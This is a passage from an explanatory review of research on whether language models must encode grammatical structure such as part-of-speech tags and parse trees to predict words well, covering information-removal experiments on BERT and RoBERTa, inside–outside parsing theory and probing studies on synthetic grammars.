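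The highest value the researchers measured for the annotations they removed from BERT was 0.42. With that value, the theorem implies that the loss rises by at least (0.42 + 0.08 − 1) × 120, or about −60 bits. This bound is true but uninformative, because it would hold even if the loss did not rise.

Line 4 makes the proof so weak. In the example, the tags account for about 50 of the sentence's 120 bits, which leaves room for 70 bits in the vector. That is far more than one word needs, so the argument does not rule out that the vector still identifies the word. Longer sentences make this worse, because *σ* shrinks as the sentence grows while *ρ* stays about the same. With *ρ* at 0.42 and the same bit counts per word, the condition would hold only for sentences of one or two words.

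A simpler argument, also not in the paper, gives a more useful limit for tags. Suppose every word has only one part of speech. A model that can predict the word can then predict its tag, so the loss on words cannot be lower than the lowest achievable loss on tags. If a vector carries no information about the hidden word's tag, the lowest achievable tag loss is the full entropy of the tags, which Pimentel and colleagues estimated at 3.61 bits (2.50 nats) for English. Any model with a word loss below that must have some information about the tag.

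The ordinary BERT-base models that Chen and colleagues trained had a masked-word loss of 1.77, which is below this limit. The comparison is rough, because BERT predicts pieces of words and some words have several possible tags. In a sense, then, good prediction provably requires part-of-speech information. But a model could meet this requirement by predicting the word "are" directly, without using the category "verb".

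### Estimating ρ

Since the sentence determines the annotation, *ρ* is *H*[*T*] / *H*[*W*]. Nikoulina and colleagues estimated it without using vectors from the model under study. They trained one sequence model to predict each word from the previous words and another to predict each tag from the previous tags, then divided the tag model's loss by the word model's. If the loss is 2.5 bits per tag and 6 bits per word, *ρ* is 0.42.

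They tried two kinds of recurrent network and a simple count-based model that uses three words at a time. For the four sets of human-made labels in the table below, the estimates differed by up to 0.05, but the order of the sets was the same for all three models. For the automatically tagged parts of speech used in a separate experiment, the estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. The count-based model took a few minutes on a laptop for 100 million tokens, while the recurrent networks took several hours on a graphics processor.

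The method works only for annotations that give each token a label. Nikoulina and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic parser could supply the entropy of whole trees, but did not try this. Their removal experiments therefore cover parts of speech and named entities, not syntax trees.

### Removing the labels from BERT

The experiments used nullspace projection, the method behind amnesic probing, on the last layer of BERT-base. Once a linear classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label, the researchers retrained the output layer to adapt it to the changed vectors and left the rest of the network unchanged. They did the same with SGNS, which gives each word one fixed vector. The two models' losses are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

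| Labels removed | Number of labels | ρ | Rise in loss, BERT | Rise in loss, SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 66 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Coarse parts of speech, UD | 17 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| Fine parts of speech, UD | 50 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.79 |
| Parts of speech, OntoNotes | 48 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 2.04 |

In both models, the loss rose more for annotations with a higher *ρ*, as Nikoulina and colleagues expected. This makes *ρ* a promising way to predict how much a property matters before experimenting on a model. But every value of *ρ* is far below what the proof needs, so the theorem does not cover these results. Even where the theorem applies, it sets only a minimum for the rise in loss, and a higher minimum does not guarantee a larger rise.

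To get more values of *ρ*, the researchers made artificial annotations. They started with the 48 OntoNotes tags and repeatedly merged the two rarest until every word had the same tag. In one example, the tags for "when" and "to" become a single tag, X. Each merger lowers *ρ*, which ends at zero. Removing these annotations from BERT again raised the loss more when *ρ* was higher.

The loss rose more steeply above a *ρ* of about 0.4. The paper attributes this to a change in the most common label, from the merged label, which covers many words, to the singular noun, which covers far fewer. Guessing the most common label is then much less accurate, so the procedure has to run longer to reduce the classifier to that accuracy, and it removes more from the vectors. This is a problem because part of the rise in loss then depends on how long the procedure runs.

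The number of labels also matters, because each step removes as many directions as there are labels. With 48 tags, 16 steps could remove all 768 dimensions of BERT-base's vectors, while with 17 tags it would take 46 steps. In the merging experiment, the number of tags falls together with *ρ*, so their effects are hard to separate. The number of labels cannot be the only factor, since named entities have the most labels and caused the smallest rise. But most words are not part of a name, so guessing "no entity" is already very accurate, and the procedure could probably stop early.

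Nikoulina and colleagues do not report the random-direction control that Elazar and colleagues used in amnesic probing, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the labels.

### What the projection leaves behind

The theorem requires *x̃_i* to have no information about the annotation, so that even the best possible probe would fail. Nullspace projection removes only the information that linear classifiers can use, and only about the word's own tag, while *T* in the theorem is the annotation of the whole sentence. A vector could pass the experiment's test and still reveal the tags of all the other words.

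Nikoulina and colleagues erased the tags from BERT's last layer, which is followed only by the output layer. They argue that retraining the output layer cannot bring the tags back, because it also separates words linearly. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether BERT's final predictions depend on linearly readable tags. But the proof covers all the information in the vector, including any that a linear layer can't read, so a theorem that matched the experiment would have to be about usable information instead.

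### When adversarial removal fails

The researchers also tried to remove the labels during training, with a method called gradient reversal. A classifier learns to predict the labels from the model's vectors. The method reverses the classifier's training signal before it reaches the model, so the model learns vectors from which the labels are hard to predict. A setting, *λ*, controls how strong the reversed signal is.

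The method often failed to remove the tags. These are the results of applying it to a RoBERTa that had already been trained normally:

| λ | Language-modelling loss | Accuracy of a tag classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 2.65 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 5.81 | 88.0% |
| 100 | 6.47 | 82.8% |
| 1,000 | 6.27 | 86.5% |

The loss tripled after adversarial training, yet a classifier could still identify most of the tags. Always guessing the most common tag would be right 12.6% of the time. A large rise in loss is therefore not evidence that the model lost its grammatical information.

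When the researchers trained RoBERTa from scratch with gradient reversal, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The loss rose by 6.16 for both named entities and parts of speech, although *ρ* was about 0.2 for named entities and between 0.34 and 0.43 for parts of speech. Nikoulina and colleagues think that the strong reversed signal pushed the network into a poor solution from which training could not recover. With SGNS, the classifier still got 46.6% of parts of speech right in the best case.

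### Any informative labels would do

The proof does not depend on *T* being linguistic. It would work equally well if *T* recorded the first letter of each word, or whether the word has an even number of letters. In the extreme case, *T* is the sentence itself. Then *ρ* is 1, and the theorem means only that removing all information about the sentence from a vector also removes all its information about the word.

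The theorem also covers Hewitt and Liang's control labels, which assign one random tag to each word type, because the sentence determines them. Real tags are partly predictable from the tags before them, since a determiner, for instance, often comes before a noun. Random tags should be harder to predict in this way, so they might well have a higher *ρ*. By the logic of the theorem, good prediction would then depend at least as much on the random labels as on grammar. Removing such labels from BERT would help test whether linguistic categories matter beyond the amount of information they carry. The merged tags are similar to random labels, since a category that combines "when" and "to" has little linguistic basis, and they followed the same trend.

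Nikoulina and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They grant that their result "might not seem surprising a posteriori", since removing information that depends strongly on the text should make the text harder to predict. They reply that much of the probing literature treats the same connection as surprising when it finds linguistic structure in a model. They suggest using *ρ* to look for annotations that depend less on the text, because it really would be surprising if a language model rediscovered those.

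That is a sensible use of *ρ*, but the theorem then implies little about grammar in particular. Other theoretical work starts from text that a known grammar generated.

### Optimal prediction when a grammar produces the text

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for expanding symbols, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". The rules apply repeatedly until only words are left. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each rule also has a probability, so the grammar determines how likely every sentence is. A language model trained on text generated from the grammar is given only the words, not the symbols behind them.

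Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that a standard parsing method, the inside–outside algorithm, achieves the lowest possible loss in predicting hidden words from such a grammar. The algorithm computes two probabilities for each symbol *A* and each run of words from *i* to *j*:

```
inside,   α(A, i, j):   the probability that A expands into exactly these words

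outside,  β(A, i, j):   the probability of all the other words in the sentence,
                        with A filling the gap from i to j
```

It builds the inside probabilities from short runs to long ones. For rules that expand one symbol into two,

```
α(A, i, j)  =  Σ_{B,C} Σ_k  P(A → B C) · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j)
```

so the algorithm considers every way of dividing the words between *B* and *C*. It then works from the whole sentence down to single words to get the outside probabilities. For a hidden word at position *i*, the best possible prediction is

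```
P(word | all other words)  =  Σ_A  P(A → word) · β(A, i, i) / Σ_B β(B, i, i)
```

Suppose "are" is hidden in "The keys to the cabinet are here", and the outside probabilities give a plural verb a share of 0.9 and a singular verb 0.1. If "are" makes up 30% of plural verbs in this invented grammar and "is" makes up 30% of singular verbs, then "are" has a probability of 0.27 and "is" has a probability of 0.03.

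The theorem shows that parsing is enough for optimal prediction, but not that it is necessary, because any other method that arrives at the same probabilities has the same loss. Even perfect predictions are not always enough to identify the grammar, because two grammars can give every sentence the same probability but different trees. For example, one grammar might group the items of a list from the left and the other from the right.

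Size is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues calculated that their exact construction needs about 1,600 attention heads in each layer for a 1,600-symbol grammar of English derived from the Penn Treebank, while BERT-base has 12. Keeping only the most common symbols and compressing them reduced this to 15 heads, but raised perplexity by 8.6% and made parsing somewhat worse. The construction still needs about two layers for each word of the longest sentence.

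### Trained networks on the same kind of text

To see what training produces, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on 10 million sentences generated from the English grammar. Only the grammar's rules determine which words occur together in these sentences, so a probe cannot rely on ordinary meaning. A linear probe on the standard 12-layer model recovered phrase structure with an F1 of 71, compared with 82 for the inside–outside algorithm, which is given the grammar, and at most 41 for the vectors at layer 0.

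A version with only one layer scored 63, eight points below the 12-layer model, but it predicted words almost as well. Its perplexity was 110.6, against 106.7 for the 12-layer model, a difference in loss of about 0.04 nats. Much of the structure is also local, since a small neural probe given the layer-0 vectors of three neighbouring words reached an F1 of 63.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors contain the algorithm's intermediate results, which are the probabilities that a given run of words forms a phrase. The neural probe's predictions had a correlation with the true values of 0.93 for runs of two words and 0.77 for runs of ten. A control task with a random value for each pair of words gave 0.66 and 0.68, so the evidence is good for short phrases and weak for long ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be using a different mechanism that happens to contain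 these probabilities.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used much harder artificial grammars. Their sentences can be hundreds of symbols long, and a short stretch usually has many possible analyses. They point out that training may never find an optimal solution, even if one exists, so they trained GPT-2-sized causal models and probed the last layer for the hidden symbols above each token. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent on the hardest grammar.

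| Model | Just above the tokens | Middle of the tree | Just below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original design | 100 | 94.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with rotary position encoding | 100 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 with fixed, uniform attention | 100 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa, a masked model | 100 | 96.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, untrained | 71.3 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

The trained causal models encode nearly all of the hidden tree, although they were trained only on its lowest level. The masked model encodes the levels near the root less well. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually predict a missing token from the 20 or so tokens around it, without analysing the whole string. If so, a model can do well at masked prediction without encoding the highest levels of the tree, even though the best possible prediction would use them.

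In the causal models, tokens at the end of a phrase tend to attend to the ends of neighbouring phrases, much as a parsing algorithm combines adjacent phrases into larger ones. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the models parse in a similar way. But the task can be done without this attention pattern. The model with fixed attention cannot adapt its attention to the sentence's structure, yet it matched the true grammar's probabilities better than the original GPT-2 did on this grammar.

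A similar result has been proved for a simpler language. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied sequences of correctly matched brackets, which a textbook algorithm handles by keeping a list of the brackets still open. They proved that a two-layer transformer can predict the next bracket optimally with many different attention patterns, including uniform attention. In their experiments, trained models with at least 97% accuracy usually did not show the attention pattern that matches the textbook algorithm. These models may still have had hierarchical information. The proof assumes that the first layer already encodes how deeply each bracket is nested, and it shows that good prediction does not determine how the rest of the network uses that information.

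### Structure as a condition for learning

A network might need grammar because its training text is limited, even if another method could reach the same loss with unlimited data. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies randomly generated grammars in which each symbol expands into two or three others. It describes an algorithm that groups neighbouring symbols by their statistics, infers one level of rules, and repeats this one level up. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with sentence length, and the amount deep networks needed matched this prediction. Earlier work had shown that, for a simpler version with a fixed tree shape, learners that do not reconstruct the hidden tree need more than a polynomial amount of data.

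This comes closer to proving necessity than any result about loss alone. But the networks were trained with correct answers to name the symbol at the root of the tree, which is a different task from predicting words.

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) extended the approach to prediction by training small GPT-2-style models to predict the last symbol of a sentence. The grammar had three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level. The test sentences, in which every symbol expands into three, have about 10¹⁶ possible forms, too many for a model to memorise.

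The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and the grammar determines the loss at each plateau. A model that uses only the two preceding symbols, and cannot tell whether the last group has two members or three, should level off at about ln 2 + 0.75 · ln 2, or 1.21 nats. If it can tell, the loss should fall to ln 2, or 0.69. Reaching lower plateaus requires deeper rules. The models' losses agreed well with these predictions, and at each stage a linear probe became able to read the hidden symbol needed for the next improvement.

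Here one can calculate exactly how much each piece of hidden structure improves prediction. Parley did not alter the hidden symbols to check that the models depended on them, and it does not yet prove how models learn them during training. Applying the method to English would require knowing the grammar that produced the text, and English sentences depend on much besides grammar.
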